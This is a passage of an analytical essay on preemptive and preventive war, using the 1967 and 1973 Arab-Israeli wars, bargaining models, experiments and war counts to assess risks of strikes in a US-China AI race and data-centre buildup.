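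New warnings came in the spring. On 24 April the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told the government that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May. Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure and raised the army's readiness, at considerable expense. When no attack came, Zeira's forecast had proved right and Elazar's alert seemed unnecessary, which made it harder to argue for another expensive alert in the autumn.

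These alarms were not necessarily false. The report of December 1972 said that Sadat might not go through with his order. A leader can intend to attack, prepare for it and then postpone it, and an outside observer may be unable to tell this from a bluff.

When Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered in the autumn of 1973, Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt was holding one of its regular large exercises and that Syria, which had recently lost several aircraft to Israeli fighters, was probably afraid of an attack. King Hussein of Jordan came to Israel in secret to warn Meir, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014), and other sources gave warnings too, but Dayan accepted military intelligence's assessment. American intelligence did not correct the mistake. During the war, the State Department's intelligence chief complained that the Israelis had brainwashed themselves and then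 the Americans.

The innocent explanations began to look less plausible only in the last days before the war. Soviet advisers' families suddenly left Cairo and Damascus, and Soviet ships left Egyptian waters. Aerial photographs taken on 4 October showed how Egypt and Syria had deployed their forces. Egypt also moved two divisions from the Cairo area to the front during the week before the war, according to a Mossad telegram in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*.

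After the war a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the failure. It blamed military intelligence for holding on to the conception and Zeira for promising the army more warning than he could deliver. Its interim report of April 1974 recommended dismissing Zeira, Elazar and four other officers. The report did not judge the responsibility of ministers, but public anger still forced Meir to resign.

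The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), also puts much of the blame on individuals, above all Zeira. He argues that Zeira let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were switched on when they were not, so they were reassured when the devices produced no warning. If he is right, the evidence was easier to interpret than the outcome suggests, and a less confident intelligence chief might have understood it in time.

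### The morning of 6 October

The final warning came from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian with access to Sadat who spied for Israel. He met the head of the Mossad in London, and his warning reached Meir by telephone at 3:50 a.m., according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Marwan allowed a one percent chance that Sadat would change his mind at the last minute. He had said the attack would come before dark, but this became six o'clock as Israeli officials passed the message on.

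Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two senior ministers at 8:05. Elazar proposed destroying the Syrian air force at noon and then Syria's anti-aircraft missiles, so that Israeli aircraft could operate freely against the Syrian army once it attacked. He said this would give Israel a huge advantage and save many lives, according to the minutes quoted in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. He did not demand an immediate decision, saying that there were still four hours and that the Americans might confirm by noon that the attack was certain.

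Dayan was against striking even five minutes before the Arabs did. Zeira still doubted there would be a war, reasoning that Sadat had not given the order and must know he would lose. Meir found a strike "very tempting" but said that this was not 1967 and that other countries would not believe Israel.

They argued at greater length about the reserves. Dayan wanted to call up 50,000 to 60,000 men, because calling up more before any shots were fired would make Israel look like the aggressor. Elazar wanted 200,000. He thought the world would blame Israel anyway, and he preferred to take the blame and win. Accounts differ on the result. *Striking First* describes a compromise of 100,000 to 120,000 men, while in the Israel State Archives account Meir sided with Elazar. In Ynetnews's version, she began with a gradual call-up and moved towards Elazar's position during the meeting, which may explain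 the discrepancy.

Meir formally put off the decision about the strike, but two hours later, at 10:15, she gave up the option by promising the American ambassador that Israel would not attack first. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had the promise relayed to Moscow and Cairo, then told an Israeli diplomat that the United States had made a commitment on Israel's behalf. The full cabinet met at noon, and ministers were debating what to do about Syria if only Egypt attacked when the sirens sounded at two.

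Kissinger had given Meir good reason to fear losing American help. He had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel appear to have started a war. Meir had also seen American pressure force Israel to withdraw after it attacked Egypt together with Britain and France in 1956. Tsoref recalls in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that she was then foreign minister and led the diplomatic struggle that ended in the retreat.

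The land that Israel had taken in 1967 also made a strike harder to justify. Foreign governments had tolerated a first strike by a small country with enemies close to its cities, but in 1973 the fighting would begin far from most Israelis. Striking first would also have removed the best proof that a strike was necessary, an unprovoked attack by Egypt and Syria. Washington was not yet convinced that such an attack was coming, and the two countries could have claimed that they were only responding to Israel's.

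### What restraint cost and what it bought

By the afternoon of 7 October, Syrian units had almost reached the bridges over the Jordan, and Egyptian troops had surrounded many Israeli outposts along the canal. Meir told her colleagues that if Israel faced the same choice again, it would have to "ignore the world and let the army start". Tsoref considers this the only time she expressed regret during the war, but Meir's office journal suggests that her doubt lasted longer. Israel State Archives' *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word* describes her as tormented during the first days by uncertainty about the decision not to strike first.

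After the war, Elazar maintained that a first strike would have changed its course and might have saved many lives, according to JTA's *Elazar Says Mrs. Meir Overruled His Recommendation for a Pre-emptive Strike*. But he had lost his post over the war's early failures and had a reputation to defend. He also said then that he had wanted to strike both Egypt and Syria, whereas the plan in the minutes concerned Syria, and bombing Syria would not have stopped the Egyptians from crossing the canal. The attack came at two, so the air force would have had only about two hours, which might not have been enough to deal with the missiles.

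*Striking First* accepts that Israel's restraint in 1973 meant more casualties and a longer war, but finds it unclear whether a first strike would have denied Egypt and Syria their aims. That depends heavily on what Israel's aircraft could have done. An article on Middle East Transparent notes that historians have paid surprisingly little attention to the air force's part in the war.

Much of the early damage to Israel in 1973 came from mobilizing late. Mosaic's *Surprise Was Indeed the Key Element of the Yom Kippur War* (2023) argues, against the analyst Michael Doran, that surprise was the main reason for Israel's early failures. If so, calling up the reserves on 4 October would probably have helped more than bombing Syria at noon on the 6th. It would also have done less harm to American goodwill, though Dayan worried that even a call-up would look aggressive.

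American help came more slowly than Meir had hoped. In the early hours of 7 October her deputy, Yigal Allon, reminded Kissinger by telegram that Israel had held back for political reasons. Washington still sent no arms during the first week of the war, and by 12 October Israel's ammunition was nearly gone. Kissinger was more useful at the United Nations. He told the Israeli ambassador that he was the only one in the administration trying to delay a ceasefire while Egypt and Syria still held the ground they had taken. A large American airlift of arms followed in the second week.

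No one can say how much of this Israel owed to its restraint. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria, so the United States had its own reasons not to let them win. Meir believed that American support depended on Israel looking strong, and being attacked first had made it look weak.

The minutes and telegrams leave little doubt about why Meir refused, and historians broadly agree on her reasons, but they disagree more about whether she was right. *Striking First* argues that she was, because the Arab states had limited aims, Israel had territory to fall back on, and Israel would have needed American support in the negotiations even after a shorter war. By contrast, Israeli leaders who later debated bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor remembered 1973 as a time when fear of foreign opinion had done them serious harm.

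### Lessons of the two wars

From 1967:

- A first strike pays when it quickly destroys weapons that the enemy needs for the rest of the war. To test this, ask what the victim could still do the next morning.
- A side that shelters or disperses its most important assets gives its rival less reason to strike. Check whether each side has done so, since one may be exposed and the other not.
- A state that cannot afford to stay ready for war sets itself a deadline. Its leaders should be talking about the cost of each further week, and should become more patient if that cost falls.
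- The gain from a strike lasts only until the loser replaces what it lost. Compare the rebuilding time with the time the attacker needs.

From 1973:

- Analysts who are sure that a rival lacks something essential will explain away its preparations. The test is whether they said beforehand what evidence would change their minds.
- Each alarm that passes without an attack weakens the next one, even if the danger was real. Look for a smaller response to later warnings of similar quality.
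- A state that will need an ally's help may give up a military advantage if it cannot prove the threat to that ally first. Find out what the ally supplies and what evidence it could check for itself.
- Defensive measures can provide some of the protection that a first strike promises, if leaders take them early enough. Compare how much time those measures need with how much warning the state is likely to get.

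## Models of striking first, tested by experiments and counts of wars

Two sides that both prefer peace might still attack out of fear of each other. Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether such suspicions could build on each other until two calculating people fired.

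### Why suspicion need not multiply

In the version of the paper in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) values peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5, and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know that probability.

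If the chance that the other player attacks is 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a calculating player waits. At 60 percent, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so the player attacks. The two are equal at 50 percent.

Schelling had expected each layer of suspicion to make an attack a little more likely, but in his model the outcome is all or nothing. If neither side's reason to strike is strong enough to pass a threshold, both can see this, and suspicions such as "he thinks I think he will attack" don't make an attack more likely. If even one side's reason passes the threshold, both attack.

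He did get a spiral by assuming that people react to fear rather than calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a 5 percent chance of shooting for his own reasons, and adds half of the other's chance of shooting. Both end up at 10 percent. If each adds nine tenths instead, both end up at 50 percent. The danger depends more on how strongly each reacts to the other than on how hostile either was at the start.

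The calm result also depends on both sides knowing the true chances. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three ways they may not. A state may be unsure of its rival's aims or strength, it may see the rival's actions imperfectly, or it may not know how the rival saw the state's own actions. In the third case, a government could alarm its rival with a measure it considers routine and never realise it.

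Schelling noticed that a state can gain by becoming worse at surprise attack. Two partners who distrust each other can put separate padlocks on their vault, and if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. For the same reason, a government may want its rival to have a good warning system.

### When a first-strike advantage rules out a bargain

Schelling's players can only attack or wait, but states can also bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which Delaney relies on, Fearon asks why they do not always settle. In his example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Because both sides lose something by fighting, some such range of splits always exists.

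A first-strike advantage narrows it. Let p_f be the probability that state A wins if it strikes first, and p_s the probability that it wins if B strikes first. Let c_A and c_B be what war costs each side, as a share of what they are disputing. If A gets a share x in peacetime and B gets the rest:

- A will not attack if x is at least p_f − c_A.
- B wins with probability 1 − p_s if it strikes first, so it will not attack if 1 − x is at least 1 − p_s − c_B. That is the same as saying that x is at most p_s + c_B.

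Some x satisfies both conditions only if p_f − c_A is no larger than p_s + c_B. Rearranged, this gives Fearon's condition for a peaceful bargain:

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

In an invented case like 1967, whichever of two states, A and B, strikes first destroys the other's air force. A wins with probability 0.9 if it strikes first and 0.5 if it is struck first, and each side loses 0.15 of the value of what is in dispute by fighting. A will attack if it gets less than 0.75 of what is in dispute, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.65. Because the advantage of striking first, 0.4, exceeds the combined losses from war, 0.3, at least one side does better by attacking under any division.

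In a second invented case, the strike destroys computers but no weapons. A's chance of winning a war is 0.52 if it strikes first and 0.50 if it does not, and the costs are the same as before. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between 0.37 and 0.65. If both sides have nuclear weapons, the costs of war are far higher and the range is wider. Destroying a data centre gives neither side much reason to fear losing the war that follows, though the data centre may be as exposed as a row of parked aircraft.

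Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, warns against assuming that no agreement in the first case could suit both sides. If A got 0.8, both would be better off than in a war that A started. But nobody can enforce this agreement, and B, which would have only 0.2, could expect 0.35 by attacking first.

The 1967 war fits the first case less well than it seems to. American analysts expected Israel to win whoever struck first, though with far heavier losses if Egypt did. Fearon treats this kind of advantage separately. If striking first reduces the attacker's losses but doesn't improve its chance of winning, the range of possible bargains narrows but never closes, because the attacker still suffers some losses. Israeli leaders were more pessimistic than the Americans about being hit first, so they may have believed that no bargain was possible even if one existed.

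Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first made peace impossible even in 1914, because European governments had lived at peace for years with the same armies and railways. He thinks it made war more likely by leaving so little room for compromise that a few threatening measures were enough to eliminate it. He also points out that some offensive weapons may encourage caution, because they make total defeat as likely as total victory.

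### When a coming shift in power leads to war

The same reasoning applies to a state that expects no attack but is becoming weaker relative to a rival. In Powell's version, a declining state and a rising one divide a stream of benefits every year. The rising state would win a war with probability p today and p + Δ after its power grows. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and the winner takes the rest.

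If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If it waits, the rising state will later insist on at least what it could get by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d), and will leave at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). The rising state can be generous until its power has grown, but one generous year counts for little against a long future. War therefore pays when (1 − p)(1 − d) is larger than 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d), which simplifies to:

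Δ(1 − d) > d

The declining state fights when the coming shift, Δ, multiplied by the value that would survive a war, is larger than the value the war would destroy. Here Δ replaces p_f − p_s.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 0.4 to 0.8. Fighting now gives the declining state 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year, and waiting gives it 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. It fights. If the chance is only going to rise to 0.6, waiting gives it 0.52 and it keeps the peace. (These numbers are invented too.)

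Fearon's own condition makes war easier to justify than Powell's. Fearon treats the losses from war as happening only once, so if the future is long enough, even a small shift in power can justify fighting. Powell assumes the losses continue, which seems better for a war that might turn nuclear, since much of that damage would last.

Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Neither model requires it to fear an invasion. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled most of the region's oil could have driven hard bargains. A state that fell behind in AI might likewise fear decades of bad terms more than conquest.

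The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the same rise from 0.4 to 0.8 is spread over ten yearly steps, and both states discount the future at 5 percent a year. The rising state could hand over 82 percent of the benefits in the first year, 68 percent in the tenth and 34 percent after that, and neither side would do better by fighting at any point. If the whole rise comes in one year, the rising state has no time to compensate the other state in this way. In these models, an intelligence explosion would therefore be more dangerous than steady progress to the same point.

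Fearon also suggests that a rising state can avoid being attacked by handing its rival some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they allowed their rivals matching gains in territory. A country with a lead in AI might share chips or access to its models. This works only if the transfer is hard to reverse, since the country could withdraw access as soon as its lead was secure.

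*Hedging for Better Bets* questions whether the declining state should consider war at all. In its model, neither side knows whether their goals conflict. The declining state can respond with limited containment, which leaves a hostile rival less to gain by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation is then better evidence of good intentions, so the declining state can avoid a preventive war even when it faces a large shift in power. Such a war is rational only if the declining state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own. China and the United States disagree about a great deal, but neither can know what the other would do with a superintelligence.

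Powell describes another motive for war, which doesn't require a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the yearly cost too high. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country should then consider starting a war at the best moment. Israel faced a similar problem in 1967 with the cost of keeping its reserves mobilized, but over weeks rather than years.

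### The value of a delay

In these models, a war settles the dispute permanently, since the winner takes everything and the loser never recovers. A raid on a reactor or a data centre does not settle it, because the victim keeps its engineers and most of its wealth and can rebuild.

A hypothetical state receives 60 units of benefit a year and will receive only 40 once its rival's AI project succeeds. It discounts the future at 5 percent a year, so permanently losing 20 units a year is equivalent to losing 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 today. If it strikes, it will lose 50 units, including losses from retaliation and reduced trade. If the strike ends the project forever, the state's net gain is 350.

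If the strike delays the project by only two years, it saves 20 units a year, worth about 37 in total today, and leaves the state 13 units worse off than not striking. A second strike two years later would also leave it worse off. The delay would have to last about two years and nine months for the strike to break even. A delay of T years is worth a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T of a permanent stop, where r is the discount rate. At 5 percent, a two-year delay is worth about 9 percent of a permanent stop.

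A two-year delay could be worth almost as much to the striker as a permanent stop, if that is long enough to finish its own AI, build defences or agree on limits with the rival. But a rival that rebuilds in secret, with more money and a stronger motive, may succeed sooner than it would have without the strike. Judging a strike therefore requires estimating both how long it would delay the project and what each side would do in the meantime.

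### Attacks on programmes that do not exist

In Powell's model, the balance of power shifts without anyone choosing it, as it can through economic growth. But building a weapon is usually a government's decision, and its rivals may not be able to see it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) adds that decision to the model. If everyone can see the decision, peace holds, because the state that wants the weapon knows its rival would attack first. It therefore doesn't build, and the rival has no reason to attack.

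A state may try to finish an AI programme in secret, and a rival that knows this may strike without proof. A simplified game with invented numbers shows how. A state that completes a secret programme gains 40 points, and its rival loses 40. Building the programme takes 6 points from the builder. A strike always destroys any programme that exists. It takes 10 points from the attacker and 20 from the victim, whether or not the victim was building anything. A programme has a 50 percent chance of being discovered, and if it is, the rival strikes.

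The game has no equilibrium in which either state is predictable. If the rival struck only when it had proof, the suspect would build, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4. If the suspect always built, the rival would strike even when it saw nothing. If the rival always struck, the suspect would lose by building, so it would not build and the rival would have nothing to strike. In equilibrium, the suspect builds 40 percent of the time and the rival, when it has seen nothing, strikes 40 percent of the time.

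When the rival has seen no evidence of a programme, the probability that one exists is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or one in four. That is just high enough to justify a strike that brings a loss of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 40. Three quarters of the strikes made without proof therefore hit a state that has no programme, even though the rival knows these odds and calculates correctly.

If a strike lowers the attacker's payoff by only 4, the suspect builds less often, about 18 percent of the time. But a one in ten chance of a programme is now enough to justify a strike, so nine in ten of the rival's strikes without proof hit a country that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro also find, in their own model, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that are not arming. They apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003,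 which uncovered no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Better detection makes a strike much less likely, even if it is imperfect. With the numbers above, once the chance of detecting a programme exceeds about 57 percent, the suspect stops building and the rival has no reason to strike. If the chance falls to 30 percent, the rival strikes 73 percent of the time when it sees nothing.

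Applying this to AI needs some care, because companies in both countries are building advanced AI quite openly. A rival may still be unable to see whether a particular laboratory has begun a rush to superintelligence, and it might attack one that had not. The game also assumes that the suspect cannot prove its innocence, but a government that could let inspectors in at low risk to its secrets would often prefer that to being bombed by mistake.

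### Building AI first and striking first

In discussions of AI, "first-mover advantage" can mean the benefit of building a powerful system before anyone else or the benefit of attacking before the enemy does. The benefit of building first determines the size of Δ in the preventive model, while the benefit of striking first determines p_f − p_s in Fearon's preemptive model.

Either Δ or p_f − p_s can be large while the other is close to zero. If the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, Δ is enormous, but if bombing a data centre leaves both armies as they were, p_f − p_s is close to zero. The state that is behind then has a reason to act before its rival finishes, but it has no reason to worry about being attacked this week and can use the time to negotiate. In the opposite case, two equal powers with exposed bombers have a large p_f − p_s and a Δ of zero. They may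 be safe for years, then have only hours to decide whether to strike once a crisis starts.

Delaney calls a war that breaks out before a state completes superintelligence "pre-emptive". But the commitment problem he describes comes from a coming shift in power, so the war would be preventive. Remedies for a first-strike advantage (p_f − p_s) may do little about a shift in power (Δ), and vice versa. Hiding missiles and dispersing aircraft, for example, reduce the first-strike advantage, but they don't reduce the shift in power unless they would protect a state even from a superintelligent rival.

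Under this last condition, a lead in building AI might become a first-strike advantage. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. A state with such a system could disarm its rival by striking first. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such a system. Even if they failed, the first-strike advantage would appear only once the system existed, so it would not apply to a strike on the data centre where the system was still being trained.

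Fearon and Powell also assume that everyone knows which state will rise, but an AI race has no obvious loser at the start. If each country thinks it has an even chance of building superintelligence first, it could gain or lose by waiting. The pressure to strike should be strongest on a state that believes it will lose, and claims by its rival's AI companies to be far ahead could help persuade it of that.

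### Preemptive attack in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing else to gain. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) used a game in which two strangers each received 1,500 yen and sat at separate computers with a button on the screen. If neither pressed it within 60 seconds, both kept their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, made the other player lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button.

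Almost half of the players attacked. In another version, only one player had a working button, so that player had nothing to fear, and just one person in 26 pressed it. This is good evidence that most of the attackers were afraid rather than spiteful. The researchers also grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but this made no significant difference. 32 percent attacked members of the other group and 29 percent attacked members of their own.

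*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each player had 1,000 yen, and an attack cost the victim 500 yen rather than the 1,000 in the earlier game. Overall, 19.3 percent attacked, including 30 percent of the men and about 5 percent of the women. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "defence". Smaller potential losses may explain the lower rate, though the two experiments used different people.

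In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic calls holding back clearly the better choice, since both players earn most if neither attacks. For a single player, the better choice depends on what the other does. If both are equally quick, so that each wins half of the races to the button, attacking pays when the other player's chance of attacking is above about 18 percent in the original game and about 33 percent in the Hokkaido version. The original players were therefore right to be afraid, because nearly half of the people they faced did attack. At Hokkaido only 19 percent did, so the average attacker lost money. The results seem to show Schelling's threshold, with fear justifying itself only above it.

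Longer games give similar results. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, which wiped out that person's earnings, cut their future income and left them unable to strike back. Across four versions of the game, players showed no sign of pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and they were considerably less hostile when they trusted each other. In the *Preemptive Strikes* experiments, a higher risk of being attacked led to more strikes, partly because it made people less hopeful.

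*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the preventive model with a two-stage bargaining game in which a rising player made offers that a declining player could accept or answer by fighting. The rising player's chance of winning increased between the stages. Players fought less often when this increase was smaller and when the rising player could bind itself to a later offer, as Fearon and Powell would predict. They also fought less when they could talk or play repeatedly. High costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive war in some conditions, depending on the rising player's first offer.

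These experiments do not show how often governments would attack. The stakes were a few dollars, and the players in the button game could not talk, ask an ally for help or wait for better intelligence, whereas Israel's ministers in 1967 argued for weeks. Pressing the button also worked every time, left the victim helpless and cost the attacker a tenth of the damage it caused, or a fifth in the later version. A nuclear-armed state could still retaliate after a strike on its data centres. The experiments do show that people with no quarrel or history will attack each other if one quick move can remove the other's ability to strike.

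### Counting preemptive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter tested whether fear of surprise attack often causes wars by counting preemptive ones. He found three among the roughly 70 interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack in 1967.

Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. This excludes wars of conquest, even if the attacker also benefits from surprise, and wars against a danger some years away. Reiter argues that few wars qualify because striking first is politically damaging. It makes a state look like the aggressor and gives up whatever chance of peace remains. Golda Meir's decision not to strike first in 1973 fits this explanation well.

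All three cases are open to dispute. Lieber's objections to reading 1914 as preemptive apply here, as do Kurtulus's objections to reading 1967 that way. In 1950, American troops were advancing towards the Chinese border, and Beijing had reason to worry about what they would do when they got there. But the historian Chen Jian argues that Mao Zedong also wanted to drive the Americans out of Korea and strengthen his revolution at home. A strict coder might reduce the count to one or none. Counting every war in which fear of an early attack played some part would give a higher number, since Reiter's "mainly" excludes wars in which that fear was a secondary motive.

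A bigger problem with using the count to estimate risk is that it gives the share of wars that were preemptive, while a government in a crisis wants to know how often the pressure to preempt leads to war. Three wars would be an alarming record if that pressure had been strong in only ten crises since 1816, but a reassuring one if it had been strong in 200 (both figures are invented). The count also doesn't show how close a government came to striking first. It lists the 1973 war as not preemptive, although Israel's chief of staff asked for a first strike on the morning the war began.

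The list of wars also leaves out small attacks. Reiter relied on the Correlates of War project, which counts a conflict as an interstate war only if it kills at least 1,000 people in battle. Israel's raid on Osirak killed far fewer, as might a raid on a data centre. The count is therefore better evidence about full-scale wars than about the limited strikes that most people discussing attacks on AI have in mind.

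Preventive motives seem to be much more common than preemptive ones. Fearon thinks so, and he quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor liked to exaggerate, and the political scientist Jack Levy argues that such motives are rarely enough to cause a war alone. Still, the historical record is consistent with the models. In them, a first-strike advantage rules out peace only if it exceeds the combined costs of war, which has probably been rare. Fear of a rival's future strength can lead to war without such an advantage, and it can last for years.

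## Measurements of the AI buildup: its pace, its owners and its possible turning points

In models of preventive war, a fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one, so the danger depends heavily on how quickly a country can build up its AI. Buildings, chips and power lines take months or years to put in place. The methods that turn them into a capable AI model can improve faster, and seem to have done so in 2026.

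### From cleared land to running computers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the fastest builds it tracks. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, builders began clearing land next to an existing building on 28 February 2025, and the first computers were running by 19 October, 233 days later. After 472 days, in June 2026, the site could power 946 megawatts of computers, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. It had cost about $35.8 billion. Even so, the project missed its target, which Quartz (2026) gave as a gigawatt within 12 months; after 13 months the site had about half of that.

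Other sites have taken longer. Amazon began its campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, in September 2024 and had seven of 30 planned buildings running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). But Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the campus will not reach its full 1,925 megawatts until early 2028. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation.

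The crisis of 1914 lasted 37 days, from the assassination in Sarajevo to the invasion of Belgium. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that fitting out a data centre takes 150 days after the roof is on. An army could multiply its strength in two weeks by calling up reservists, while the Colossus 2 data centre took more than 60 weeks to approach a gigawatt.

Getting electricity often takes even longer. The article *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five years and a transmission line at about ten, with orders for gas turbines backed up into the early 2030s. One Ohio utility had to stop connecting new data centres. The International Energy Agency also sees shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, and expects some planned projects never to be built, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4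 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Companies have found ways around some of these constraints. SpaceXAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, and Meta has housed chips in tents.

China is mainly short of chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that Huawei could increase its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects a lack of advanced memory to be Huawei's main limit until about 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computers and about 7 percent of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in the summer of 2026. A US decision to export more chips could ease China's shortage faster than new factories could. CFR estimates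 that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

The AI buildup is slower than a mobilization but much faster than the Russian plan that frightened Germany before 1914, which was to enlarge the peacetime army by 40 percent over four years. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it grows by 40 percent in about three and a half months. The record for one site does not measure a country's total capacity, and doubling that total would not double the country's strength. Still, a government worried about a rival's growth has less time to wait than Bethmann had.

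### Companies instead of general staffs

Almost all the largest data centres belong to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. An earlier Epoch study of 500 AI supercomputers also found that most were privately owned, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In the first quarter of 2026, American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of the country's GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

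Companies invest this money because they expect customers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a developer can expand in tenfold steps and decide after each one whether to continue. Suppliers have to plan further ahead. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that new factories for turbines, transformers and copper wire pay off only if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. Disappointing sales could therefore slow the buildup without any diplomacy. No executive at Amazon or Microsoft can give an order like those that started the general staffs' plans in 1914, and no plan obliges one company to start when another does.

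Private ownership also removes one of the deadlines of 1967, when it was too costly for Israel to keep its reservists away from their jobs for long. A data centre earns money even while it is being kept available for a crisis. Its owners face a slower, financial pressure. In June 2026, Epoch projected that by the third quarter, five of the largest builders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would together spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Companies that borrow to cover the difference need revenue to keep growing, which gives them a reason to release new models quickly but doesn't give them a reason to want a war.

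The same machines do both civilian and strategic work. One data centre can train a model, run experiments and answer customers' questions at the same time, and its owner can divide it among several users, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, as part of a Pentagon military system, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. At its peak, the system used about as much AI as 80,000 heavy civilian users. A rival could reasonably say that such a data centre supports a war effort, although most of the people who lost service in an attack would be civilians.

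### How far governments direct the work

The American government encourages the companies and buys from them, but it mostly leaves them to decide what to build. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's basic safety-reporting rules and then issued an action plan, "Winning the Race", to remove obstacles for developers (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to bring AI into many of their systems. Washington does control some important things, above all chip exports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government also reached an accord with AI laboratories in which they agreed to establish safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

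China plans more of the infrastructure from the centre. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state project to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, in 2025. But two of the big Chinese sites in Epoch's records belong to Huawei and Alibaba. The state's target for capacity is much clearer than how much control officials have over what Chinese companies train.

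This makes intentions harder to judge than in 1914. Only the Russian government could mobilize the Russian army, so Berlin could infer something about Russian policy from the order. If Anthropic doubles the number of computers it uses for research, Beijing learns what Anthropic wants, but may wrongly conclude that Washington ordered the increase. Arbel and Tokson worry about mistakes like this. They argue that talk of a race is self-fulfilling because it makes each country read the other's investment as hostile.

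### Evidence that progress has sped up

Progress in what the computers can do may speed up or slow down even when construction is steady. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

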